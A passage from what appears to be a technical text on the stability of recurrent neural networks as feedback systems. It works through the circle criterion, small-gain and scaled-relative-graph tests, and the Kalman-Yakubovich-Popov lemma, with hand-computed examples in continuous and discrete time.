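The signal v has two parts. One is the free response v₀(t) = Ce^(At)h(0), which the linear part produces without any input and which dies away because A is Hurwitz. The other is the response to u. Let u_T equal u up to time T and zero afterwards, and write Gu_T for the linear part's response to it. The linear part reacts only to past inputs, so up to time T this response is the same as the response to u itself. Rearranging the inequality gives

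∫₀^∞ u_TᵀΛ(u_T − Gu_T) dt ≤ ∫₀^∞ u_TᵀΛv₀ dt.

Parseval's theorem turns the left side into

(1/4π) ∫ û* [Λ(I − G(iω)) + (I − G(iω))*Λ] û dω,

where û is the Fourier transform of u_T and the integral runs over all frequencies, positive and negative. Now suppose that every eigenvalue of the matrix in square brackets is at least some μ > 0, at all frequencies. Then the left side is at least (μ/2)‖u_T‖², where ‖u_T‖² is the integral of |u_T|² over time. The right side is at most λₘₐₓ‖u_T‖‖v₀‖, with λₘₐₓ the largest entry of Λ. So

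‖u_T‖ ≤ (2λₘₐₓ/μ) ‖v₀‖.

This bound does not depend on T, so the integral of |u|² over all time is finite. The state of a stable linear system with such an input returns to zero.

The same argument gives a decay rate if h, u and v are first multiplied by e^(εt). The new signals obey the same equations with A + εI in place of A, so the frequency response becomes G(iω − ε). The sector inequality still holds because every term in it is multiplied by e^(2εt). If ε is small enough, A + εI is still Hurwitz and the bracketed matrix is still positive definite, so e^(εt)h stays bounded and h decays at least as fast as e^(−εt).

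This is the circle criterion for several activations. The loop is globally exponentially stable for every bank of activations in the sector [0, 1] if A is Hurwitz and some positive diagonal Λ makes Λ(I − G) strictly positive real, that is,

Λ(I − G(iω)) + (I − G(iω))*Λ ≻ 0

at every ω and in the limit ω → ∞. For one activation, Λ cancels and the condition is Re G(iω) < 1.

The proof compares u and v only at the same instant, so it also covers activations that change with time or differ from neuron to neuron. A lemma in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) shows that, for slope-restricted activations, every positive diagonal Λ is also a valid multiplier for the differences between two trajectories, so the same test proves contraction.

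Without feedthrough, G(iω) tends to zero at high frequencies and the matrix tends to 2Λ. The condition at infinity then holds automatically, and all the definitions in the table agree. With feedthrough the limit is 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ, so the condition at infinity is the well-posedness test from the previous section. Skipping it can certify a loop that has no solutions. Consider

h' = −h + u, v = −h + u, u = max(0, v).

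Here G(s) = s/(s + 1), so 1 − G(s) = 1/(s + 1) is strictly positive real by the first two definitions in the table. But D = 1, so this is the ill-posed ReLU loop from the previous section, and the equation for v has no solution when h is negative.

A must also be checked directly, because a growing state may not appear in G. Suppose we add a second state with h₂' = h₂ that neither depends on the activations nor affects them. G does not change, but h₂ grows without limit from any nonzero starting value.

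The two-neuron network from the previous section shows what Λ contributes. Its exact condition is w < 1. With Λ = diag(λ₁, λ₂) and w > 0, the worst frequency is ω = 0, where the matrix is positive definite exactly when

2√(λ₂/λ₁) (1 − w) > 1.6w.

With Λ = I this gives w < 5/9, or about 0.56. A larger ratio λ₂/λ₁ certifies larger weights, and for any w < 1 some ratio is large enough. For w = 0.9, the ratio must exceed 51.84. Every negative w passes the test with Λ = I. The connection between the neurons enters G as 1.6w/(s + 1)², so the off-diagonal entries of the test matrix have magnitude 1.6|w|/(1 + ω²). The diagonal entries are 2 + 2|w|/(1 + ω²), which is larger at every frequency. In this example the circle criterion is exact when Λ is free, while fixing Λ = I excludes nearly half the range of positive weights.

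### A third-order plant worked by hand

Three leaky stages in a row, with one activation that inhibits the first stage, form the loop

h₁' = −h₁ − kσ(h₃), h₂' = −h₂ + h₁, h₃' = −h₃ + h₂.

All three eigenvalues of A are −1, and G(s) = −k/(s + 1)³. To apply the circle criterion, multiply the numerator and denominator of 1/(1 + iω)³ by (1 − iω)³ and take the real part:

Re 1/(1 + iω)³ = (1 − 3ω²)/(1 + ω²)³.

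With x = ω², the derivative of this expression is 6(x − 1)/(1 + x)⁴, so its minimum is at ω = 1, where it equals −2/8 = −1/4. For positive k, the largest value of Re G(iω) is k/4, so the criterion certifies every k < 4. For negative k, the largest value is |k|, at ω = 0, so the certified range is −1 < k < 4. *A Less Conservative Circle Criterion* (Materassi, Salapaka and Basso, 2008) gives the general formula for the largest upper slope that the test certifies, which is 1/max Re G(iω) with the plus-sign convention.

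The calculation also gives a decay rate. Replacing iω by iω − ε turns 1 + iω into 1 − ε + iω, and the minimum becomes −1/(4(1 − ε)³). The test still passes if (1 − ε)³ > k/4. For k = 1/2, the test proves decay at every rate below 0.5.

If the activation is a constant gain u = κv with κ between 0 and 1, the loop is stable for every k from 0 up to 8. The circle criterion certifies only half of this range, while Popov's criterion certifies all of it.

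The limit of 4 is nevertheless exact for a wider class of feedback elements. Replace the activation with a filter that has memory,

x' = −x + v, u = x.

Then v − u = x', so the integral of u(v − u) from 0 to T is x(T)²/2 when the filter starts at zero. This is never negative, so the filter satisfies the integrated sector inequality, which is the only fact about the activation that the frequency argument uses. But the poles of this loop satisfy (s + 1)⁴ = −k. At k = 4 two of them are s = ±i, and the loop oscillates without decaying. Above 4 the oscillation grows. A test that uses only the integrated inequality therefore cannot certify stability with tanh for k ≥ 4, because it would also certify the loop with this filter. Guiver and Logemann prove more generally that the circle criterion is not necessary for stability with memoryless nonlinearities, but is both necessary and sufficient for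 a class of sector-bounded operators with memory.

### Other sectors and the disc

For a general sector [k₁, k₂], the substitution u = k₁v + (k₂ − k₁)û from the previous section, with û in the sector [0, 1], turns v = Gu into

v = (k₂ − k₁)(I − k₁G)⁻¹G û.

The matrix that multiplies û is the new transfer function. Subtracting it from I leaves (I − k₁G)⁻¹(I − k₂G), so the test requires

Λ(I − k₁G)⁻¹(I − k₂G)

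to be strictly positive real, and A + k₁BC to be Hurwitz. Textbooks that use negative feedback print (1 + k₂G)/(1 + k₁G) for one activation.

For one activation the condition has a simple picture. Multiplying it by |1 − k₁G(iω)|² gives

1 − (k₁ + k₂) Re G(iω) + k₁k₂|G(iω)|² > 0,

and completing the square shows that the boundary is a circle in the complex plane. The Nyquist plot, which is the curve that G(iω) traces as ω runs from −∞ to ∞, must stay on the correct side of it. The table below restates the three cases that Krebbekx, Tóth and Das list, with the sign of G reversed to fit positive feedback. The number n is the count of poles of G with positive real part.

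| Sector | Condition on the Nyquist plot | Unstable poles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < k₁ < k₂ | stays outside the disc with diameter from 1/k₂ to 1/k₁ and encircles it n times counterclockwise | any n |
| k₁ = 0 < k₂ | stays to the left of the vertical line through 1/k₂ | n = 0 |
| k₁ < 0 < k₂ | stays inside the disc with diameter from 1/k₁ to 1/k₂ | n = 0 |

GELU belongs to the last case. Its slopes lie in [−0.13, 1.13], so the disc runs from about −7.7 to 0.88 on the real axis. The one-neuron network h' = −h + GELU(wh) has G(iω) = w/(1 + iω), whose Nyquist plot is a circle with diameter from 0 to w. The network therefore passes the test for w between about −7.7 and 0.88. With tanh instead of GELU, it passes for every w < 1.

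The first case admits unstable plants, because zero does not belong to the sector. Scholl's example is

h₁' = h₂, h₂' = h₁ − 2 tanh(h₁ + h₂),

whose linear part has the eigenvalues 1 and −1. Taking v = h₁ + h₂ and u = 2 tanh(v), the transfer function is 1/(1 − s). Its Nyquist plot is the circle with diameter from 0 to 1, and it runs counterclockwise once, which matches the one unstable pole. The disc from 1/k₂ to 1/k₁ lies strictly inside this circle whenever k₁ > 1. The ratio 2 tanh(v)/v exceeds 1 only for |v| < 1.915, so the certificate is regional. Adding the two equations confirms it: v' = v − 2 tanh(v), which brings v to zero from any start with |v| < 1.915 and from nowhere beyond.

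### Norm bounds and the small-gain condition

When all that is known of the activations is a norm bound |u| ≤ M|v|, the corresponding sector is [−M, M]. The bound does not change if u is replaced by −u, so the test may be written with either sign, as the requirement that

X = (I + MG)(I − MG)⁻¹

be strictly positive real. To see what this means, multiply X(iω) + X(iω)* by (I − MG)* on the left and by I − MG on the right. The result is

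(I − MG)*(I + MG) + (I + MG)*(I − MG) = 2(I − M²G*G).

This kind of multiplication is called a congruence, and by Sylvester's law of inertia it does not change the signs of the eigenvalues. So X + X* is positive definite exactly when all eigenvalues of M²G*G are below 1, which means that the largest singular value of G(iω) is below 1/M. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which G(iω) can stretch a vector.

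The eigenvalue condition is the small-gain condition. The linear part amplifies any signal by less than 1/M and the activations amplify it by at most M, so a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop. Guiver and Logemann quote the underlying equivalence for any square H: H is stable and H − εI is positive real for some ε > 0 exactly when (I − H)(I + H)⁻¹ has norm below 1, where the norm is the largest singular value over all frequencies. With H = X, (I − H)(I + H)⁻¹ equals −MG.

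Both formulations need G to be stable. For example, 0.5/(s − 1) has magnitude at most 0.5 on the imaginary axis, so it meets the small-gain inequality for M = 1, but its pole at s = 1 makes the loop diverge when the activation outputs zero.

Ignoring the sign of the activation makes a stability test much more conservative. The small-gain test uses only the peak size of G, which occurs at ω = 0 and is 2.08|w| for the two-neuron network and |k| for the third-order plant.

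| Test | Two-neuron network | Plant −k/(s + 1)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain, M = 1 | −0.48 < w < 0.48 | −1 < k < 1 |
| Circle criterion, Λ = I | w < 0.56 | −1 < k < 4 |
| Circle criterion, free Λ | w < 1 | −1 < k < 4 |
| Every constant gain in [0, 1] | w < 1 | −1 < k < 8 |

The last row is an upper bound, not a certificate, because no test for the whole sector can pass a loop that a constant gain in the sector makes unstable. Weights can also extend the range of the small-gain test to −1 < w < 1, by rescaling the two neurons' signals before the norm is taken, but a strongly self-inhibiting network still fails the test.

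### Scaled relative graphs

The classical criterion proves that a loop settles but does not bound how strongly it reacts to a disturbance. A newer graphical method, the scaled relative graph, supplies that bound. For every pair of input signals to a system, the graph contains the complex numbers whose magnitude is the size of the difference between the outputs divided by the size of the difference between the inputs, and whose angle is plus or minus the angle between those two differences.

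For an activation with slopes in [k₁, k₂], the scaled relative graph lies in the disc with diameter from k₁ to k₂. For a stable linear system with one input and one output, it is the Nyquist plot filled in with arcs of circles centred on the real axis. Suppose a disturbance r is added to the activation's output, so that v = G(r + σ(v)), or G⁻¹v − σ(v) = r. Suppose also that G is stable, that its inverted graph stays at least a distance d from the graph of σ, and that the two graphs remain separated as σ is scaled up from zero to full size. Then a change in r changes v by at most 1/d times as much, where the size of a change is the square root of the integral of its square.

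Without both the requirement that G be stable and the gradual growth of σ, the test can give false certificates. Krebbekx, Tóth and Das (2024) give an example in *Scaled Relative Graph Analysis of Lur'e Systems and the Generalized Circle Criterion*. In positive-feedback form, it is G(s) = 2/(s² + s + 1) with u = v. The closed loop, 2/(s² + s − 1), is unstable because it has a pole at about 0.62. But its magnitude on the imaginary axis never exceeds 2, and the graph calculation returns a finite gain, which is valid only for inputs that do not excite the unstable pole.

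Their remedy is an extended graph, which adds every point z for which the number of clockwise encirclements of z by the Nyquist plot, plus the number of unstable poles of G, is positive. This removes both the false certificate and the need for a stable G. Instead, the loop only has to be stable for one constant gain κ in the sector, which can be checked on the extended graph with the Nyquist criterion. The proof then expands the activation's disc outwards from κ.

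Their test case for an unstable plant is, with the sign reversed,

G(s) = −3/((s − 2)(s/10 + 1)),

with an activation whose slope is 1 for |v| ≤ 1 and 2 beyond. The 2024 paper gives the distance as 1/4. Krebbekx, Tóth and Das (2025), in *On the Nyquist Criterion and the Scaled Relative Graph for SISO systems*, correct it to 1/3, so the gain is at most 3. The correction checks out by hand: at ω = 0, the inverse of G is 2/3 and the nearest point of the disc from 1 to 2 is 1. Small, slow disturbances come arbitrarily close to the factor 3.

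The method cannot certify every unstable plant. With a constant gain κ, this plant is stable only if κ > 2/3. A leaky ReLU whose smaller slope is above 2/3 would pass, but tanh and ReLU fail unless v stays in a limited range.

The 2025 paper also gives a version that needs no scaled relative graph. If the loop passes the circle criterion, its gain from r to v is at most 1/d, where d is the distance from the curve 1/G(iω) to the disc with diameter from k₁ to k₂. For the plant −k/(s + 1)³ with k = 2, minimising over ω gives d = √2 − 1, so the gain is at most 2.41. The gain is already 2 when the activation is zero and only the plant acts, so the bound is close to the best possible.

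The other extension in that paper covers a nonlinear plant under a controller that integrates its error and so has infinite gain at ω = 0. The paper applies it to a pendulum, θ'' + θ' + sin θ = torque, with two such controllers. The distances are about 0.19 and 0.81, so the gain from the target angle to the actual angle is at most about 5.3 with the first controller and 1.2 with the second. In simulations where the pendulum swings from hanging to upright, it oscillates less under the second controller.

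These theorems cover systems with one input and one output. Proving stability for a network with many neurons still requires a multiplier Λ and a matrix inequality that holds at every frequency.

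## Turning the frequency test into a Lyapunov function: the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma

The integral argument behind the circle criterion shows that the state converges, but it does not produce a Lyapunov function. The KYP lemma provides one. If the strict frequency inequality holds, some quadratic function V = hᵀPh decreases along every trajectory, and P solves a matrix inequality that does not contain ω.

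### The lemma for positive real functions

The oldest form of the lemma concerns a single transfer function F(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B + D with output y = Ch + Du. It assumes that (A, B) is controllable, meaning that inputs can steer the state from zero to any point, and that (A, C) is observable, meaning that every nonzero starting state shows up in the output. Then, for any ε ≥ 0, the shifted function F(s − ε/2) is positive real exactly when there are a positive definite P and matrices L and U with

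PA + AᵀP = −LᵀL − εP,
PB = Cᵀ − LᵀU,
UᵀU = D + Dᵀ.

These equations describe ordinary positive realness when ε = 0 and strict positive realness when ε > 0. The lecture notes *Absolute stability* define strict positive realness by such a shift.

The equations are an energy balance. Differentiating V = hᵀPh along h' = Ah + Bu and substituting them gives

V' = 2uᵀy − |Lh + Uu|² − εV.

If V/2 is the stored energy, then uᵀy is the power supplied and the other two terms are losses. For the resistor and capacitor in parallel, which has F(s) = 1/(s + 1), the equations hold with P = 1, L = 0, U = 0 and ε = 2.

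To prove that the equations imply positive realness, take any complex vector u and any s that is not an eigenvalue of A, and let x = (sI − A)⁻¹Bu. Then sx = Ax + Bu and F(s)u = Cx + Du, so

u*(F(s) + F(s)*)u = 2Re(x*Cᵀu) + u*(D + Dᵀ)u.

Replace Cᵀ by PB + LᵀU and D + Dᵀ by UᵀU. The right side becomes

2Re(x*PBu) + 2Re(x*LᵀUu) + |Uu|².

Since Bu = sx − Ax, the first term equals 2Re(s)x*Px − x*(PA + AᵀP)x, which is (2Re(s) + ε)x*Px + |Lx|². Collecting the squares gives

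u*(F(s) + F(s)*)u = |Lx + Uu|² + (2Re(s) + ε)x*Px.

Both terms are nonnegative whenever Re(s) ≥ −ε/2. Because P is positive definite, the first equation also implies that every eigenvalue of A has real part at most −ε/2. So F(s − ε/2) is positive real.

This direction needs neither controllability nor observability, as Alpay and Lewkowicz (2010) prove in *The Positive Real Lemma and Construction of All Realizations*. They also consider the case where P is not positive definite, in which the number of negative eigenvalues of P is an upper limit on the number of poles of F with positive real part. For example, F(s) = 1/(1 − s) has a pole at s = 1. With A = 1, B = 1 and C = −1, the equation PB = Cᵀ gives P = −1, so V = −h² is not a Lyapunov function.

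The function (s + 3)/((s + 1)(s + 2)), which meets only the weakest definition of strict positive realness, shows the role of ε. Take A with rows (0, 1) and (−2, −3), B = (0, 1)ᵀ and C = (3, 1). The equation PB = Cᵀ fixes two entries of P, and the first equation then forces P to have rows (11, 3) and (3, 1). This gives PA + AᵀP = diag(−12, 0), which has a zero eigenvalue, so ε must be zero. With zero input, V' = −12h₁², so V momentarily stops falling whenever h₁ = 0.

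### The general form and its hypotheses

The positive real lemma is a special case of a statement about any quadratic expression q(h, u) = (h, u)ᵀQ(h, u), where Q is symmetric. The following two conditions are equivalent if A has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis:

- q(h, u) < 0 for every complex u ≠ 0 and h = (iωI − A)⁻¹Bu, at every real ω and in the limit ω → ∞, where h = 0;
- some symmetric P makes Q + [[PA + AᵀP, PB], [BᵀP, 0]] negative definite.

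For complex vectors, q uses the conjugate transpose. The matrix added to Q in the second condition represents V' as a quadratic form, so the condition means q(h, u) + V' < 0 for every nonzero pair (h, u). The first condition tests only sine waves. V returns to its starting value over each period of a sine wave, so P has no effect on this condition. *Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems* (2026) states the lemma in this form and adds a generalised version for a limited range of frequencies. That version needs a second unknown matrix and a controllable pair (A, B). A global stability test must cover all frequencies, so it uses the ordinary version.

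The strict lemma does not need controllability, but the non-strict version can fail without it. Megretski (2010) shows this with a one-state example in *KYP Lemma for Non-Strict Inequalities and the associated Minimax Theorem*. A continuous-time version of the example has A = −1, B = 0 and q = 2hu. The input does not affect the state, so every sine wave has h = 0 and q = 0, and the non-strict frequency inequality holds. The matrix inequality would require 2hu − 2Ph² ≤ 0 for all h and u, but h = 1 and u = P + 1 violate it for every P.

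| Frequency inequality | Hypothesis on A and B | Matrix inequality |
|---|---|---|
| strict at every ω and at infinity | A has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis | strict |
| non-strict wherever it is defined | (A, B) is controllable | non-strict |
| non-strict, but strict for at least one ω | inputs can influence every eigenvalue of A on the imaginary axis | non-strict |

Scholl uses the last version because B in a Lur'e system describes where the activations act, and they may not reach every state. For a sector such as [0, 1] with D = 0, the strict inequality at one frequency holds automatically, since G(iω) tends to zero as ω → ∞.

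A network with a stored bias shows why the hypothesis in the last row matters. Let

h₁' = −h₁ + σ(h₁ + ch₂), h₂' = 0,

with c ≠ 0. The constant h₂ acts as the bias, and it gives A an eigenvalue at 0 that the activation cannot influence. Since G(s) = 1/(s + 1), Re G(iω) ≤ 1 at every frequency, with equality only at ω = 0. But no P solves even the non-strict inequality. This is correct, because for σ(v) = v the state obeys h₁' = ch₂ and grows without limit. Megretski's most general strict version avoids the trap by testing all pairs with iωh = Ah + Bu, including those with u = 0, instead of G alone.

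Many of these cases cannot arise in a recurrent network. The pair (A, B) is always controllable when B = I, as in the network of Erichson and colleagues. In the Hopfield form, where A = −I and B = W, the pair is controllable exactly when W is invertible.

Books often state the positive real lemma for a minimal realisation, one that is controllable and observable; *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) is an example. *On Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov Lemma for Stabilizable Systems*, by Collado, Lozano and Johansson, weakens controllability to stabilisability, meaning that some linear feedback makes the system stable. Every Hurwitz A meets this condition without feedback. *The Yakubovich-Kalman-Popov Lemma and Stability Analysis of Dynamic Output Feedback Systems*, by Johansson and Robertsson (2005), also drops controllability, to analyse controllers that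 estimate the plant's state.

### Why testing sine waves is enough

The easy direction of the general form is the calculation above with Re(s) = 0. If iωh = Ah + Bu, then

(Ah + Bu)*Ph + h*P(Ah + Bu) = −iωh*Ph + iωh*Ph = 0,

so the matrix inequality reduces to q(h, u) < 0. The hard direction must produce a P from the frequency inequality alone.

Megretski's argument works by contradiction. Suppose that the strict frequency inequality holds but no P solves the matrix inequality. As P varies, the matrices Q + [[PA + AᵀP, PB], [BᵀP, 0]] form a flat set, and this set never meets the convex set of negative definite matrices. A hyperplane therefore separates the two. In terms of matrices, there is a nonzero symmetric H with no negative eigenvalue such that

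trace(H(Q + [[PA + AᵀP, PB], [BᵀP, 0]])) ≥ 0 for every symmetric P.

Since P can be arbitrarily large and of either sign, its contribution to the trace must be zero, which leaves trace(HQ) ≥ 0. Write H = [[X, Y], [Yᵀ, Z]]. The contribution vanishes for every P exactly when

AX + BYᵀ + XAᵀ + YBᵀ = 0.

The crucial step is to write any such H as a sum of terms (hₖ, uₖ)(hₖ, uₖ)*, where each pair satisfies iωₖhₖ = Ahₖ + Buₖ for some real ωₖ or has hₖ = 0. The pairs correspond to sine waves, with hₖ = 0 as the case of infinite frequency. Then trace(HQ) is the sum of the values q(hₖ, uₖ), which the frequency inequality makes negative, a contradiction. Megretski carries out this argument in discrete time and then transfers it to continuous time. *On Integral Linear Constraints on Convex Cones* (Vladu, Megretski and Rantzer, 2026) proves the non-strict version by splitting whole trajectories of such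 matrices in the same way.

The matrix H is also evidence that a certificate cannot exist. You and Gattami (2014), in *H infinity Analysis Revisited*, use this kind of duality to compute the peak gain of a linear system, and their method also returns the sine wave that attains the peak. For the one-neuron network with the sector [0, 1], the expression to test is q = 2u(wh − u), and the matrix inequality requires

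[[−2p, p + w], [p + w, −2]]

to be negative definite. The four entries add up to 2(w − 1) whatever p is. A negative definite matrix must have a negative sum, so no p works when w ≥ 1. Here H is the matrix of ones, which corresponds to the constant signal h = u at ω = 0.

Gannot (2019), in *Frequency Criteria for Exponential Stability*, gives a shorter proof for controllable systems that also explains what P measures. The available storage at a state h₀ is the most energy that one can extract while steering the state from h₀ to zero. Because the system is controllable, a fixed input can first bring the state from zero to h₀ using finite energy. The combined trajectory starts and ends at zero, so by Parseval's theorem the frequency inequality implies that it cannot yield net energy. The available storage is therefore at most the energy used to reach h₀, and is finite. It is a quadratic function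 of h₀, and its matrix solves the non-strict inequality. Every other solution lies between this one and the required supply, the least energy needed to reach h₀ from zero.

For the one-neuron network, the strict inequality holds for p strictly between

(1 − √(1 − w))² and (1 + √(1 − w))².

At w = 1/2, p can range from 0.086 to 2.914. At w = 1 the range shrinks to the single point p = 1, which satisfies only the non-strict inequality. This agrees with the network's behaviour, since σ(v) = v gives no convergence at w = 1.

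### The inequality for the sector [0, 1]

Now apply the lemma to the circle criterion with D = 0. Along the loop,

V' = 2hᵀP(Ah + Bu) = hᵀ(PA + AᵀP)h + 2hᵀPBu.

The sector bound gives 2uᵀΛ(v − u) ≥ 0, where v = Ch. Adding this nonnegative number to the right side can only increase it:

V' ≤ hᵀ(PA + AᵀP)h + 2hᵀPBu + 2uᵀΛCh − 2uᵀΛu.

The right side is the quadratic form of one matrix, so V' ≤ (h, u)ᵀM(h, u) with

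M = [[PA + AᵀP, PB + CᵀΛ], [BᵀP + ΛC, −2Λ]].

If P is positive definite with largest eigenvalue λₘₐₓ, and M is negative definite with largest eigenvalue −μ, then V' ≤ −μ|h|² ≤ −(μ/λₘₐₓ)V. The state therefore decays exponentially at a rate of at least μ/(2λₘₐₓ) for every choice of activations in the sector. The condition that M be negative definite is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in P and Λ.

The sector part of M is q = 2uᵀΛ(Ch − u). On a sine wave Ch = G(iω)u, so q equals

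−u*[Λ(I − G(iω)) + (I − G(iω))*Λ]u.

By the KYP lemma, for a given Λ and a Hurwitz A, the LMI has a solution P exactly when the circle criterion holds with that Λ. Any such P is positive definite, because the top left block of M makes V decrease along trajectories of h' = Ah, and these converge to zero, where V = 0, so V must be positive where they start. Conversely, a positive definite P that solves the LMI proves that A is Hurwitz. The LMI therefore rules out the hidden growing state h₂' = h₂, which does not appear in G. That state would put 2P₂₂ on the diagonal of PA + AᵀP, so the LMI would force P₂₂ to be negative, and P could not be positive definite.

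The three equations for positive real functions reappear if F = Λ(I − G), which has output matrix −ΛC and feedthrough Λ. They give

V' = −|Lh + Uu|² − εV − 2uᵀΛ(v − u).

The one-neuron proof at the start used this identity with Λ = 1/2, L = −1, U = 1 and εV = (1 − w)h².

For calculations by hand, it is easier to eliminate u. The value of u that makes the quadratic form of M largest is ½Λ⁻¹(BᵀP + ΛC)h, and substituting it gives the equivalent condition

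PA + AᵀP + ½(PB + CᵀΛ)Λ⁻¹(BᵀP + ΛC) ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means negative definite. This step is a Schur complement, and the result is a Riccati inequality. Scholl shows that the LMI, the Riccati equation and the equations with L and U are solvable under the same conditions if (A, B) is stabilisable and the block that multiplies u alone is negative definite. A Riccati solver can handle larger systems, while the LMI makes it easy to search for the widest admissible sector at the same time. The LMI for 100 neurons with 100 states has 5,050 unknowns in P and 100 in Λ, so solver cost and accuracy matter in practice.

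Certifying a chosen rate α requires only adding 2αP to PA + AᵀP, which corresponds to replacing A with A + αI in the frequency test. For one neuron with 0 < w < 1, choosing p = w and Λ = 1 certifies every rate below the exact worst-case rate, 1 − w.

With several neurons, the LMI can miss some quadratic Lyapunov functions. Scholl connects the step that adds the sector term to the S-procedure, a standard way to combine quadratic inequalities. With a single quadratic constraint, this step excludes no valid quadratic V. But each neuron adds its own constraint, so with several neurons V may decrease for every activation in the sector even though no diagonal Λ satisfies the LMI.

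### An explicit certificate for the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron network, A has rows (−1, 1.6) and (0, −1), B = I and C = wI. The simplest candidate, V = h₁² + h₂², fails at w = 0.5. With σ(v) = v, the state (1, 1) moves with velocity (1.1, −0.5), so V' = 2(1.1 − 0.5) = 1.2. V increases because neuron 2's input to neuron 1 makes h₁² grow faster than h₂² shrinks. Giving h₂² a weight λ makes the decay of neuron 2 count for more, and at this state V' = 2(1.1 − 0.5λ), which is negative for λ > 2.2.

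Take Λ = diag(1, λ) and P = (2 − w)Λ. Then PB + CᵀΛ = (2 − w)Λ + wΛ = 2Λ, and the Riccati form of the LMI reduces to

(2 − w)(ΛA + AᵀΛ) + 2Λ ≺ 0.

Writing out the entries, the matrix on the left is

[[−2(1 − w), 1.6(2 − w)], [1.6(2 − w), −2λ(1 − w)]].

It is negative definite exactly when w < 1 and its determinant is positive, that is, when

λ > 1.6²(2 − w)²/(4(1 − w)²).

At w = 0.5 the threshold is 5.76, and at w = 0.9 it is 77.44. A suitable λ exists for every w < 1, so the LMI certifies every network in the family that is absolutely stable for the sector.

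The frequency test has lower thresholds, 0.64 at w = 0.5 and 51.84 at w = 0.9. For each w, the KYP lemma guarantees a solution P for every λ between this threshold and the higher one, although P = (2 − w)Λ is not a solution there. At w = 0.5 and λ = 1, for example, P = diag(0.3, 1.5) works. The Riccati matrix then has rows (−0.28, 0.48) and (0.48, −1) and determinant 0.0496, so it is negative definite.

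The choice of P also affects the certified rate. For 0 < w < 1, take P = wΛ instead. The condition for decay at rate α becomes

λ > 1.6²/(4(1 − w − α)²),

so every rate below 1 − w has a certificate. The price of a fast rate is a large constant in the bound on |h(t)|. For w = 0.5 and α = 0.4, λ must exceed 64. Since the eigenvalues of P are w and wλ, the constant √(λₘₐₓ/λₘᵢₙ) equals √λ, which is then more than 8.

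### Without feedthrough, PB = Cᵀ

When D = 0, the equation UᵀU = D + Dᵀ implies U = 0, and the second equation becomes PB = Cᵀ. The handbook *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* lists this case separately, requiring that PA + AᵀP have no positive eigenvalue and that PB = Cᵀ.

This case arises when the activation has no upper slope bound. For the sector [0, k], the test function is I − kG. Dividing by k gives the equivalent test function I/k − G, which tends to −G as k grows without limit. Requiring −G to be positive real amounts to using only the sign condition uv ≥ 0.

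If B = I and the network's weights are W, then −G(s) = −W(sI − A)⁻¹ has output matrix C = −W, and the condition PB = Cᵀ becomes P = −Wᵀ. Since P is symmetric and positive definite, W must be symmetric and negative definite. Any recurrent network with even slightly asymmetric weights fails this test, and the closed-form stability conditions for recurrent networks have the same restriction.

The frequency response shows the cause. Let A = −I and let W have rows (−1, a) and (−a, −1). Then the eigenvalues of −G(iω) − G(iω)* are

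2(1 ± aω)/(1 + ω²),

and one of them is negative as soon as ω > 1/|a|. With a = 0.1, the test fails at every frequency above 10. At high frequencies the asymmetric part of W contributes a term that shrinks like 1/ω, while the useful part shrinks like 1/ω².

An upper slope bound removes the difficulty because it adds the constant I/k to the test function, and this constant does not shrink as the frequency grows. The example passes the circle criterion for the sector [0, k] exactly when a² < 4(1 + k)/k². For tanh or ReLU, where k = 1, this allows |a| up to about 2.83. When a = 0.1, it allows k up to about 401.

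### The discrete-time lemma

For a network that runs in steps, h_{k+1} = Ah_k + Bu_k, the Lyapunov function must fall from one step to the next. The change in V is (Ah + Bu)ᵀP(Ah + Bu) − hᵀPh, and adding the sector term as before gives the LMI

[[AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB + CᵀΛ], [BᵀPA + ΛC, BᵀPB − 2Λ]] ≺ 0.

The corresponding frequency condition is

Λ(I − G(z)) + (I − G(z))*Λ ≻ 0 at every z with |z| = 1,

and A must have all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle. The easy direction again takes one line. If zh = Ah + Bu, the change in V is (|z|² − 1)h*Ph, which is zero on the circle. *A frequency-domain analysis of inexact gradient methods* (2019) notes that this version sometimes goes by the name Kalman–Szegő lemma. If A has eigenvalues on the circle and (A, B) is controllable, one can first move them away with a linear feedback, because this changes neither the validity of the frequency inequality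 nor the solutions P. Gao and Zhou, in *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Discrete-Time Strictly Positive Real Matrices*, relate the lemma to the different discrete-time definitions of strict positive realness, including for realisations that are stable and observable but not minimal.

The discrete-time version needs no separate condition at infinity because the unit circle has no point there. Megretski converts between the two versions with the map z = (r + s)/(r − s), for some r > 0, which takes the imaginary axis to the unit circle and s = ∞ to z = −1. The matrix P stays the same, while A becomes (rI + A)(rI − A)⁻¹. This conversion is a proof device, and the resulting system is not the one that Euler steps produce.

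In discrete time, the restriction is stricter than symmetry. The last of the three equations for positive real functions becomes UᵀU = D + Dᵀ − BᵀPB. If D = 0, the right side cannot be positive and the left side cannot be negative, so BᵀPB = 0, and B = 0 because P is positive definite. The frequency domain gives the same result. The average of G(z) over the unit circle is D, so if D = 0, a nonzero G cannot have a nonnegative real part everywhere on the circle. A discrete-time certificate therefore always needs an upper slope bound, even if W is symmetric.

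For the plain recurrent network h_{k+1} = σ(Wh_k), with A = 0, B = I and C = W, choosing P = Λ reduces the LMI to

WᵀΛW ≺ Λ.

With one neuron this means |w| < 1, whereas the continuous-time network allows every w < 1.

A strict continuous-time certificate does survive small Euler steps. With step length Δt, the matrices become I + ΔtA and ΔtB. If the multiplier is ΔtΛ and P is unchanged, the discrete-time matrix equals

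Δt(M + Δt[A B]ᵀP[A B]).

Since M is negative definite, so is this matrix when Δt is small enough, and a given step size can be confirmed by checking this one matrix numerically. The neuron h' = −h + tanh(−3h), which oscillates with Δt = 1, has G(z) = −3Δt/(z − 1 + Δt). The largest real part of G on the unit circle is 3Δt/(2 − Δt), at z = −1, so the discrete test passes exactly when Δt < 1/2. No larger limit holds for the whole sector, because σ(v) = v gives h_{k+1} = (1 − 4Δt)h_k, which stops decaying at Δt = 1/2.

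## Checking every frequency at once: Sylvester's law of inertia and numerical tests

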